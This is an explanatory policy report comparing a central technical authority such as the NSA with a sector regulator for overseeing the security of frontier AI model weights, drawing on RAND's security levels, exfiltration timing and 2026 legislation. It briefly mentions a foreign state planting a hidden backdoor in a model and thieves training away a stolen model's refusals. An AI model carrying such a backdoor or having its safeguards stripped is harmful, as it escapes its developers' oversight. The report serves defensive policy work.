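# Central Technical Security Authorities and Sector Regulators: Who Should Oversee the Security of Frontier AI Model Weights

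## What has to be protected, from whom, and who could oversee it

An AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude is, at its core, a very large file of numbers called weights. A company trains the model by passing enormous amounts of data through thousands of chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished file and has suitable computers can run the model. Foreign intelligence services therefore have good reason to want the weights of the most capable models, known as frontier models, and some former security officials now argue that guarding them is too important to leave to the companies alone.

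States already oversee security through two kinds of body. A central technical authority is a government body with deep security expertise that serves all sectors, such as the defensive arm of the US National Security Agency (NSA) or the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A sector regulator has legal power over one industry. It sets duties, inspects, and penalises those who fall short, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with nuclear power plants. Which kind suits frontier AI depends a good deal on what a thief would take and which thieves the companies can already stop.

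### Why a copied model is worth having

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, provides the most widely used framework for this problem. It focuses on the weights because they are so expensive to produce, citing estimates that training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the architecture, which specifies how the weights are arranged, and the computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These prices are dated, but a thief still avoids the cost of training.

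The owner also cannot take the copy back. After a password leak, a company can change its passwords so the stolen ones stop working, but it has no comparable way to disable stolen weights.

The thief's lead over rivals shrinks with time, but a stolen model can still do anything dangerous it could do on the day of the theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a competitor could train its own equally capable model two years later with an eighth of the computing.

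Many safeguards sit outside the weights file. Companies screen requests with separate programs (classifiers), check who their customers are, and keep logs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ in that Fable 5 runs behind broader blocking classifiers. Someone who stole the file would get neither model's classifiers. Other safeguards, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests, are part of the weights and would be copied with them, but whoever holds the weights can weaken those habits through further training. In this respect a stolen model would resemble the models that companies publish for free download, whose weaknesses CBS News summarizes in the headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

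RAND's researchers list five settings in which a company has to protect model weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. To protect the weights, the company therefore has to protect its training infrastructure, which consists of the data centres, chips, networks, code and staff access it uses to train and run the model.

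### Distillation is a different problem

In distillation, which was widely publicised in 2026, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Just Security describes this as a "student" model learning to replicate the behaviour of a "teacher". Distillation is easy to confuse with the theft of weights, but it does not involve copying them. The technique is well established and often legitimate.

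On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that coordinates US infrastructure security, issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, they alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But they wrote that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

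Someone who steals a model's weights has the original model, including abilities the company never offered to the public. A distiller ends up with an imitation that is good mainly at whatever the distiller asked about, and still has to pay for training. A company defends against distillation by watching its customers' accounts, and against weight theft by watching its own network, buildings and staff.

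Distillation and theft of the weights are not entirely separate problems. RAND's researchers count distillation among the ways to steal a model, since a close enough imitation serves the same purpose. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April that such campaigns let foreign firms release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises an argument in the company's report that every legitimate-looking route a company closes makes outright theft of the weights comparatively more attractive. A government that succeeds against distillation should therefore expect more attempts to steal the weights.

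### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six national-security officials and fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, to work out who might steal weights and how. They identified 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine groups. Four cover ordinary computer attacks: running unauthorised code, abusing credentials, breaking the access controls, and bypassing them. The other five cover exploiting weaknesses specific to AI; eavesdropping and gaining access to isolated networks; physical entry; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or a planted job candidate.

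For each route, the experts then rated from 1 to 5 how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed in a single operation. RAND calls these classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines one security level for defending against each.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand | Examples | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
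| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort (OC2) | Individual hackers; capable groups with other priorities | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Copy-resistant interfaces, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions (OC4) | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Output limits enforced in hardware, four independent layers |
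| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | The handful of targets such a state cares about most | Stored weights on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

Only eight of the 38 attack routes scored as infeasible for all three lower classes and feasible for OC4 or OC5. For many of the others, an intelligence service's advantage is its money, its patience and the number of attempts it can make. A state in OC4 can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security is still exposed if one of its technicians can be bribed.

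A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but SL5 is defined only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to" do so, and RAND's researchers wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Their experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off all attackers. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, an overseer can make attacks by the most determined states harder but can't promise safety from them. The researchers also warn that their lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so somebody would have to turn them into rules before an inspector could enforce them.

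### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Weights have one property that helps the defender, which is that they are big. The time needed to send a model out over a network is

time in seconds = (parameters × bytes per parameter × 8) ÷ bits per second.

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored as one byte. Copying that file out would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a decent home connection. It would take about 93 days at 1 megabit per second and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an unremarkable speed inside a data centre.

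So if a company caps outgoing traffic, stealing the weights takes months instead of minutes. Anthropic relies on this. When it announced ASL-3, its own security and safety standard, it explained that limits on outbound traffic make the size of the weights a security advantage. AI for Less Suffering reproduces the passage.

The months of delay help only if someone is monitoring the network. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so 93 days is a short time in which to catch one. The cap also has to apply to the total data leaving through all exits, and it has to be protected from the administrators who could raise it.

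Limiting output works badly where the model serves the public, because there the company wants data to flow out. Sending 100 characters of text a second to each of ten thousand users takes 8 megabits per second, and at that rate a terabyte of weights could leave in under twelve days. This may be part of why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would interfere little with legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it.

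A traffic cap does not prevent several kinds of loss. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so a person can still carry a copy out of the building. The cap also does not protect a second, less guarded copy elsewhere. Nor does it stop distillation, which trains another model on the answers that the developer's model gives its users, because the cap has to let those answers through. Algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training cheaper or better, take up far less data than the weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

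### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three of the five, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). The rating came from two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Their account would be weak evidence on its own, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, agrees with it. She told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes her and adds, as context for the alarm, that US officials had just revealed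 that both companies had developed software able to break certain encryption standards that protect financial systems and national-security information.

In the weight security appendix to its August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July, Anthropic says it designed its ASL-3 protections for cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws are out of scope. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard needed to stop them. The appendix lists ten controls, starting with limits on outgoing bandwidth and two-person approval for access to weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that six of the ten have caveats, which are redacted, and that the appendix does not identify which six. Outsiders can therefore learn which attackers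 Anthropic does not claim to stop, but they cannot judge how well it stops the rest.

SL3 includes protection against insiders, such as disgruntled employees. A company that defends well against criminal gangs but leaves its more sophisticated insiders out of scope has therefore not clearly reached SL3, which is consistent with Rosen's "not even fully".

Earlier assessments reached similar conclusions. In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had talked to insiders at the leading companies and found that some of the companies had "pitiful" protection against espionage. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, places most companies at SL2 to SL3, and the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the frontier companies at roughly SL3. None of these assessments is based on a published audit against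 the RAND lists, so they cannot establish a trend. But they agree that the leading companies have not reached SL4, the first level meant to protect against state attackers. Known incidents at AI companies are separate evidence, and they give no reason to think these assessments are too harsh.

### Why companies may spend too little

A company whose model weights are stolen still has the model, but no longer has exclusive use of it. If the thief uses the copy to attack hospitals or equip a military, other people bear that harm. Economists would call this an externality, and simple algebra shows how it affects the company's security budget.

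Suppose a security measure costs C and lowers the chance of theft by Δp. Let F be the company's own loss from a theft and H the loss to everyone else. The company gains from the measure when Δp × F is larger than C, while society as a whole gains when Δp × (F + H) is larger than C. A measure whose cost lies between those two amounts is worthwhile for society but not for the company. For example, suppose a measure costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of theft by five percentage points, F is $10 billion and H is $90 billion. The company would decline the measure because its expected saving is only $500 million, even though the expected saving for society is $5 billion. Nobody knows H for a real frontier model, and it may be close to nothing for a weaker model, so this reasoning suggests that companies will spend too little on security but not how much too little.

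Competition makes C larger than the amount a company spends on security. Mehta, citing Rosen, reports that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer staff access to sensitive material, all of which could slow model development. A company that accepts this delay alone loses ground to its rivals. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing heatedly with each other and with China in 2026 while heading toward stock-market listings, which made it a poor time for either company to slow down voluntarily. A rule that binds every domestic company removes the disadvantage against domestic rivals, because they all slow down together, but not the disadvantage against foreign developers.

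Companies have good reason to protect weights from criminals and commercial spies even without a regulator, because weights are among their most valuable assets and theft would threaten their revenue. This may explain why they have reached roughly SL3. They have less reason to defend against state attackers without regulation, because most of the extra harm would fall on others and the cost of defence rises steeply.

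Incentives may not explain all of the gap. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching SL5 will take perhaps five years of research, and RAND expects it to also require help from the national-security community. If both are right, even a willing and well-funded company could not reach SL5 this year. The choice of overseer depends on how much of the gap is technical and how much is unwillingness to pay, because fines do not supply missing technical knowledge and classified briefings do not compel a company to spend.

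### Two kinds of overseer, five functions

Oversight can be divided into five jobs. *Intelligence* means learning which attackers are active and warning their targets. *Standards* means deciding what protection is enough. *Testing* means having skilled people imitate a real attacker, with permission. *Inspection* means checking that the required measures exist and work, and *sanction* means penalizing those who fail. The NSA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cover these jobs very differently.

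| Function | Central technical authority: NSA | Sector regulator: NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Collects its own, from foreign communications | Depends largely on other agencies |
| Standards | Guidance, mostly advisory for private companies | Binding rules and licence conditions |
| Testing | Strong in-house skills; private companies must agree | Compulsory, including mock armed attacks on plants |
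| Inspection | No general right to enter private companies | Inspectors enter by right, and some work at the plant permanently |
| Sanction | None over private companies in general | Fines; can suspend or revoke a licence |

The NSA's work in the summer of 2026 shows what a technical security authority can contribute. On 26 August it joined the FBI and the military's Cyber National Mission Force in a warning about QTFY, a hacking group linked to China that targets military systems and critical infrastructure (NSA, 2026). The distillation advisory followed two weeks later. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that it listed which American model each Chinese firm had gone after and how the firm disguised its requests. A nuclear-style regulator would have struggled to produce either document. But the NSA would not have penalized a private company that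 read both and changed nothing.

In the December coverage, Mehta reports that two former officials want different things. Rosen wants AI companies to have access to classified threat assessments and specialised government expertise, which a central authority can provide. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who earlier led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", which would take somebody with the power to enforce the requirements.

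For the most part no such body exists yet. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025. It finds that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices law. Anthropic (2026), one of the 12 companies, proposed in a June 2026 policy framework that frontier developers test their models for catastrophic risks and publish the findings, under a government agency that could act on them.

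## The case for a central technical authority

Supporters of a central technical authority argue that a company that has to keep out the Chinese or Russian intelligence services needs help from people who study those services full-time, most of whom work for governments. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, call the security of frontier AI labs "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". In practice, most supporters make the fairly modest request that the NSA, or a body like it, give AI companies the sort of help it already gives to defence contractors.

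### What an intelligence agency knows

A company's security staff usually learn about an attack when it reaches the company's systems. An agency that intercepts foreign communications may learn about it earlier, while the attackers are still choosing a target, renting servers or looking for an employee to approach. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the government should share its intelligence and its long cybersecurity experience with AI companies. Mehta reported a similar proposal from Rosen, who called for companies to get classified threat assessments.

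*After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also recommends that US intelligence track rival countries' computing, research and movements of technical talent. This could help defenders, because an agency that knows which problem a foreign laboratory is stuck on can guess which of an American company's teams and files that country's spies will target.

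Intelligence agencies also know attack methods that nobody has published. They collect zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An agency that uses a flaw for its own spying has a reason to keep it secret. But the agency can try the flaw on a company that agrees to a test, at some risk of revealing it, and tell the company whether its other layers of defence held. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's security levels, argues that commercial testing firms cannot replicate the techniques of state-sponsored operations.

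Few people have these skills, but there are also few companies that need them, so one expert team could get to know each company well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had six members when CSET described it. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts, often competing with AI companies' salaries, and would start without the central authority's access to intelligence.

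It is less clear how far the NSA's lead extends. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models (probe them for dangerous abilities and weaknesses). Rosen and Covino say the government's frontier AI expertise is in CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests models under voluntary agreements, and want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. This disagreement matters less for protecting weights, because finding out what a model can do takes different skills from breaking into the company that owns it, and no civilian agency has the NSA's experience of breaking into computer systems.

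Companies can hire people with some of that experience. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. A former officer brings skills and good habits, but loses access to current intelligence on leaving the service. Private testers are also more capable than the argument for a central authority sometimes assumes. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, a small Indian security firm, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI, so OpenAI did not need the NSA to find its next weakness. The expertise argument is therefore strongest for SL4 and SL5, where the attackers are intelligence services, and fairly weak for the levels below.

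### From first warning to incident response

The NSA already has an office for this kind of work. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center works with private firms, and The Blaze's *NSA to launch AI Security Center to oversee development and integration* reported that the agency put its new AI Security Center there in 2023. In June 2026 the president gave that centre a larger job. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the NSA's director and three other senior officials to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, a deadline that fell in the autumn. The partnerships may cover threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, staff vetting, data-centre security, research that companies cannot do alone, and technical support like that given to defence contractors.

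The work begins when the agency learns that a foreign service is interested in a company and warns the company what to look for. But the most useful details often reveal how the agency got them. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the committee sent to the full Senate in May, lists some of the usual remedies. Analysts can write a report with a "tear line", below which they repeat the facts without the source, or lower the classification of a summary so that more people may read it. CSET concedes that some intelligence will remain too sensitive to share. It also wants companies to share information with the agency, since they see attacks on their own systems that no agency sees. Microsoft and OpenAI already work together to monitor attacks.

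A central authority can also advise companies on hardening, which means removing weaknesses before anyone exploits them. BABL AI's *NSA Unveils Comprehensive Guidance for Secure Deployment of AI Systems* describes earlier NSA guidance that covered model weights and recommended hardening the interfaces used to access them and adding hardware protections. Agencies can give this kind of advice even when they cannot share intelligence because, as CSET points out, they have long run their own secure facilities. Nevo wants the NSA to go further and share its techniques for auditing both source code and compiled programs, since leading labs have codebases of up to billions of lines, too many to check by hand.

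An adversary test then shows whether the advice worked. Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. The testers would exploit undisclosed software flaws (zero-days), enter buildings, deceive staff, and use an employee's login to see how much damage a disloyal insider could do. Commercial testers do several of these things too, but they lack the government's stock of zero-days. Nevo's proposal also includes a power to make companies fix critical findings quickly, which the June memorandum does not mention.

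Between tests, the agency can help watch the network. The NSA offers defence contractors a filter on domain-name lookups, the step in which a computer finds the address of the site it wants to contact. The filter blocks any lookup that matches a list of malicious sites. Foreign intelligence improves the list because it can identify servers that an attacker has rented but not yet used. Rosen and Covino want the NSA to extend its existing partnership model to AI developers and to the data centres that hold weights, again for companies that agree. The filter only catches intruders whose software tries to contact a site on the list, so it would miss an employee who carries the weights out on a memory card.

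Responding quickly to an intrusion can prevent a complete theft. At the one-megabit traffic cap in the earlier example, copying a terabyte takes about 93 days, so a team that finds the intruder on day 60 is still in time. In the US, the FBI usually leads the investigation, CISA helps the victim recover, and the NSA supplies technical knowledge. The White House memorandum defines "AI incident response" but, strangely, doesn't include it in the list of services for companies. After a completed theft, an intelligence agency can at least look abroad for signs that somebody is running the weights, which a domestic regulator has no means of doing.

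### The sprint toward SL5

The case for a central technical authority rests on the need for research into new defences as well as on helping companies use existing ones, because the research has to be done before anyone can require the results. SL5 was out of reach when RAND defined it, and CSET expects that even developing the option to protect some weights from states could take years, because companies want large numbers of strangers to keep using those same models.

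Nevo proposes a government-led programme lasting two to three years. Nevo starts from the same market failure that the algebra of F and H describes and adds one example. A foreign state might plant a hidden backdoor in a model and save it for a war, so the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime.

The proposal covers software, hardware, staff, buildings and the joint operations that connect them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure code automatically and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. For hardware, the government would license or release some of the anti-tamper technology it has been reluctant to share. For buildings, a feasibility study would lead to small pilot sites that run finished models, and then to full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The joint operations would include the live-fire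 exercises and a dedicated intelligence programme on threats to AI systems.

Nevo calls the aim "optionality", meaning that the country would develop the tools now and decide later how widely to use them. The research would not in itself slow anyone down, which makes the approach attractive to companies worried about delay. It also postpones the hardest decision, because Nevo leaves open whether companies would adopt the tools by choice, for a reward or under a legal requirement.

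Unreleased internal models might be the first candidates for such protection. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the theft of these models is the real risk to the US. They should also be easier to isolate, because no public service depends on their output.

The sprint offers only limited support for a single authority, because the White House would coordinate it and more than a dozen bodies, including the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, CISA and CAISI, would do the work. The NSA would lead or share the parts that need intelligence and code-breaking expertise. On this evidence, a central authority is well suited to providing attack expertise and threat intelligence, but it would not adequately replace research funding.

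### What Congress asked the NSA to write

Congress has already given the NSA one task that directly concerns model theft, which began with two bills in 2025. In the House, Representative Darin LaHood proposed that the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook". It would have included a plan for highly secure, government-run AI systems, in case security needs ever became that high (Congress.wiki, 2025). Senator Todd Young introduced the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), which called for detailed NSA guidance on protecting the most dangerous models. The bill defined these models by the harm their theft would do, and its examples included systems that match human experts in weapons science or cyberattacks.

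Neither bill became law in that form. Instead, Congress put a shorter provision, without much of the Senate bill's detail, into the annual defence act, which took effect on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (AGORA, 2025) requires the NSA's director to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The director has to identify vulnerabilities and the parts of the supply chain and development process that would help an adversary most, and set out strategies for preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks.

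| | Senate bill, 2025 | Section 6601, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced attackers | Hostile states |
| Model weights | A required topic | No mention |
| Insider threats and staff vetting | A required topic | No mention |
| Contact with companies | NSA must engage leading developers, including through site visits | NSA may collaborate with companies that agree |
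| Deadlines | First report to Congress in 180 days, final report in 365 | None |
| Public version | Required | NSA chooses between classified and unclassified |
| Duty on AI companies | None | None |

The last row is the same in both columns. Even the stronger bill would have bound only the NSA.

Nearly a year after enactment, the agency does not appear to have published the guidance. The NSA's public list of AI releases included nothing on model theft in July 2026. The list is incomplete, though, and the law allows the director to classify the guidance and share it only with selected recipients, so companies may have a document that the public has not seen. If the agency has not issued the guidance, Congress has little basis to object, because the law sets no deadline and requires no report.

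The nearest public advice is the NSA's March 2026 guidance on the AI supply chain. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* describes it as covering data, models, software, hardware and outside services. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, it advises organisations to identify their subcontractors and demand an "AI Bill of Materials", a list of what went into a system. That helps against attacks through suppliers, one of RAND's nine groups of attack routes, but the guidance contains much less about a state that has already reached the server holding the weights.

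### The June order and the December statement

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June 2026, made the most publicised addition to the NSA's role. It created a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

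This test assesses the model and doesn't show whether the company could keep it from being stolen. The order requires security precautions, including against insiders, when the government receives access to a model, but it sets no equivalent requirement for the company that built it. The designation could still help identify which weights most need guarding if another rule made use of it, though the order itself rules out a mandatory licence.

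Six months later, the NSA's influence seemed larger than the order suggests, or was at least disputed. VandeHei reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. VandeHei stresses that the companies had not broken it, which makes this a weaker claim than the one Mehta relays. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. The NSA then issued a public warning and specific guidelines. VandeHei adds that the agency acts "like a secret regulatory regime", examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slowing them.

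The NSA denied part of this two days later. It told Axios that it was not slowing down technology but working with the labs on defence, and that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement confirms the collaboration but does not name the companies or the services they receive, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the June memorandum's list the agency has delivered.

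The encryption episode is good evidence for the central-authority position in one respect, because companies brought an alarming discovery to a body that could understand it, and the body acted. But the administration only requested a pause, and VandeHei could not establish that every company complied.

The intelligence bill for the 2027 financial year would strengthen this help, but companies would remain free to ignore even a precise warning. The version reported by the Senate Intelligence Committee would have the NSA start a three-year pilot programme within 180 days of enactment to share intelligence with AI developers and infrastructure operators that serve the intelligence agencies or the Pentagon. The NSA would also offer researchers a subsidised test-bed for studying the security of commercial models, with the vendors' consent, and share the resulting advice for companies to use voluntarily.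 The sharing programme "shall not establish standards, requirements, or best practices" for AI development.

### Advice that a company can ignore

That freedom is the main objection to the approach. Discussing the June order in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Diana Kelley of Noma Security said that a voluntary process "could look reassuring without materially reducing risk" unless it included independent testing and real consequences. Neuberger's call for binding requirements supports the same objection. In a later study of compliance models, RAND classes closer collaboration on standards, intelligence and expertise as a form of self-regulation.

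Government help improves a company's incentives somewhat, because it lowers the cost of protection. In the earlier example, a measure cost $1 billion and saved the company an expected $500 million. If free expertise from the NSA brought the cost below $500 million, the company would adopt the measure without being told to. But advice alone will probably fail for measures like isolating the company's network, because NSA engineers can't give back the months it would lose to a rival.

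The usual reply is that a central authority can have binding powers too. In the US, CISA issues Binding Operational Directives that civilian federal agencies must follow, and the White House order directed it to issue more within 30 days. But the directives don't bind private companies, and a president cannot easily change that alone. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security firm Black Duck told SecureWorld that voluntary review was "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress".

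France's parliament gave this kind of power over private companies to its central authority, ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency that works under the prime minister. The military planning law of December 2013 covers "operators of vital importance", public and private organisations in fields such as energy and telecommunications whose failure would seriously harm the country. The law lets the prime minister set binding security rules for their most important systems. Operators must report serious incidents and must undergo and pay for security checks by ANSSI or an inspector it approves. They may also have to install approved detection equipment. In a major crisis, the state can order specific measures. A 2018 law lets ANSSI place detection tools on the networks of telecoms and hosting companies when it knows of a threat to operators of vital importance or public authorities.

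ANSSI therefore performs three of the five functions that the NSA lacks the power to impose on private companies in general: standards, inspection and, through the courts, sanction. Unlike the NSA, ANSSI is separate from its country's intelligence services, though they pass information to it. Its record supports the claim that a central technical body can give orders to private companies, but does not show whether an intelligence agency could do the same and keep their trust.

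A company that finds an intruder may call an adviser the same afternoon, but wait for its lawyers before calling a body that can fine it. The ban on standards in the Senate's intelligence bill makes sense as a way to keep companies sharing information. France addresses their reluctance by making incident reports compulsory. This works for intrusions that a company has noticed and is willing to classify as serious, but less well for the vague early suspicions that an intelligence agency would most like to hear about.

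The size of the penalty also matters. Under the 2013 law, an operator that ignored its duties after a formal warning risked a fine of €150,000 for the person responsible, or €750,000 for the company. The larger fine is less than a tenth of one percent of the cost of a $1 billion security measure. An authority with ANSSI's powers over frontier AI companies would need far heavier fines to change their decisions, or the power to stop them from training or running a model until they had fixed the problem.

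## The case for a sector regulator

People who favour a sector regulator think the main problem is that a company can read every warning the NSA sends it and still decide that acting on them would cost too much. In their view, the leading AI companies know roughly what better security involves but hold back because it would slow them down. A regulator would put them under a legal duty, inspect them regularly, and impose severe penalties if they failed to comply.

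### A duty, an inspector and a sanction

Anne Neuberger put this position briefly in December 2026, when she said that the companies "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to" (quoted in Mehta). If they could do more with the people and techniques they already have, then part of the security gap is due to unwillingness, and a legal order can close that part. Neuberger is a former NSA official, so she is also unlikely to underrate what an intelligence agency can offer.

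The results of voluntary effort give the argument some support. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. Rosen said nearly the same of OpenAI and Anthropic 27 months later. These statements are too rough to measure progress between the two dates, but anyone who expected voluntary commitments to bring the industry to SL4 by now should be disappointed.

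A legal duty would also change arguments inside a company. A security chief who wants to delay a product launch by a month has to persuade colleagues that the security risk justifies the lost revenue. Under a legal duty, the security chief could say that launching now would be illegal. Voluntary promises provide weaker support because the company can rewrite them. They also differ between companies. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on different collections of standards and set different thresholds for when a model needs more protection.

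*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have the government set those thresholds. National laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would help write a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be based on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. Applied to weights, it would determine how dangerous a model has to be before its owner must protect it against states, which each company now decides for itself.

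The same proposal would put independent examiners inside the companies, as the US does with large banks and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. An examiner who stays, or returns often, can notice problems that a single visit would miss. For example, after the company passes an audit, its engineers might raise the cap on outgoing traffic for a product launch and never lower it again, leaving the company exposed.

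### What RAND took from other industries

Mitch and colleagues provide the most detailed design for such a regulator, so it is worth knowing what it rests on. Their text says they studied seven US compliance regimes, but their list has eight. They cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, contractors with classified information, defence contractors with other sensitive data, cloud services for federal agencies, health records, and payment cards. (A later comparison table leaves out the cloud programme, which may explain the seven.)

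They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk because a new administration had just taken office. The interviews mostly covered which security measures the companies found hard and how the government could help. The design of the regulator is therefore based mainly on the case studies.

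Those regimes arose for different reasons. On the grid and in payment cards, one careless firm can cause trouble for the others, so the industries had reason to write common rules themselves. Chemical and nuclear rules exist because a disaster would mostly hurt people outside the company. Stolen weights look more like the chemical and nuclear cases, for the reason given earlier with F and H.

From the comparison, Mitch and colleagues draw four elements that a working regime needs.

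The overseer needs enough *leadership and institutional capacity*, which includes legal power as well as staff and skill. For years NERC, the electricity industry's own standards body, ran a voluntary scheme that some utilities did not fully follow. Congress made its standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

The *security requirements* can be prescriptive, naming the measure, or outcome-based, naming the result. A rule requiring a fence is prescriptive and easy to check, but makes little sense for a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus. An outcome-based rule requiring the university to keep intruders away from the chemicals suits it better, but an inspector then has to judge whether its locks and guards are good enough. Firms may comply with a prescriptive rule without thinking about whether it makes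 them secure, and may use the freedom of an outcome-based rule to spend too little. Most of the regimes mix the two.

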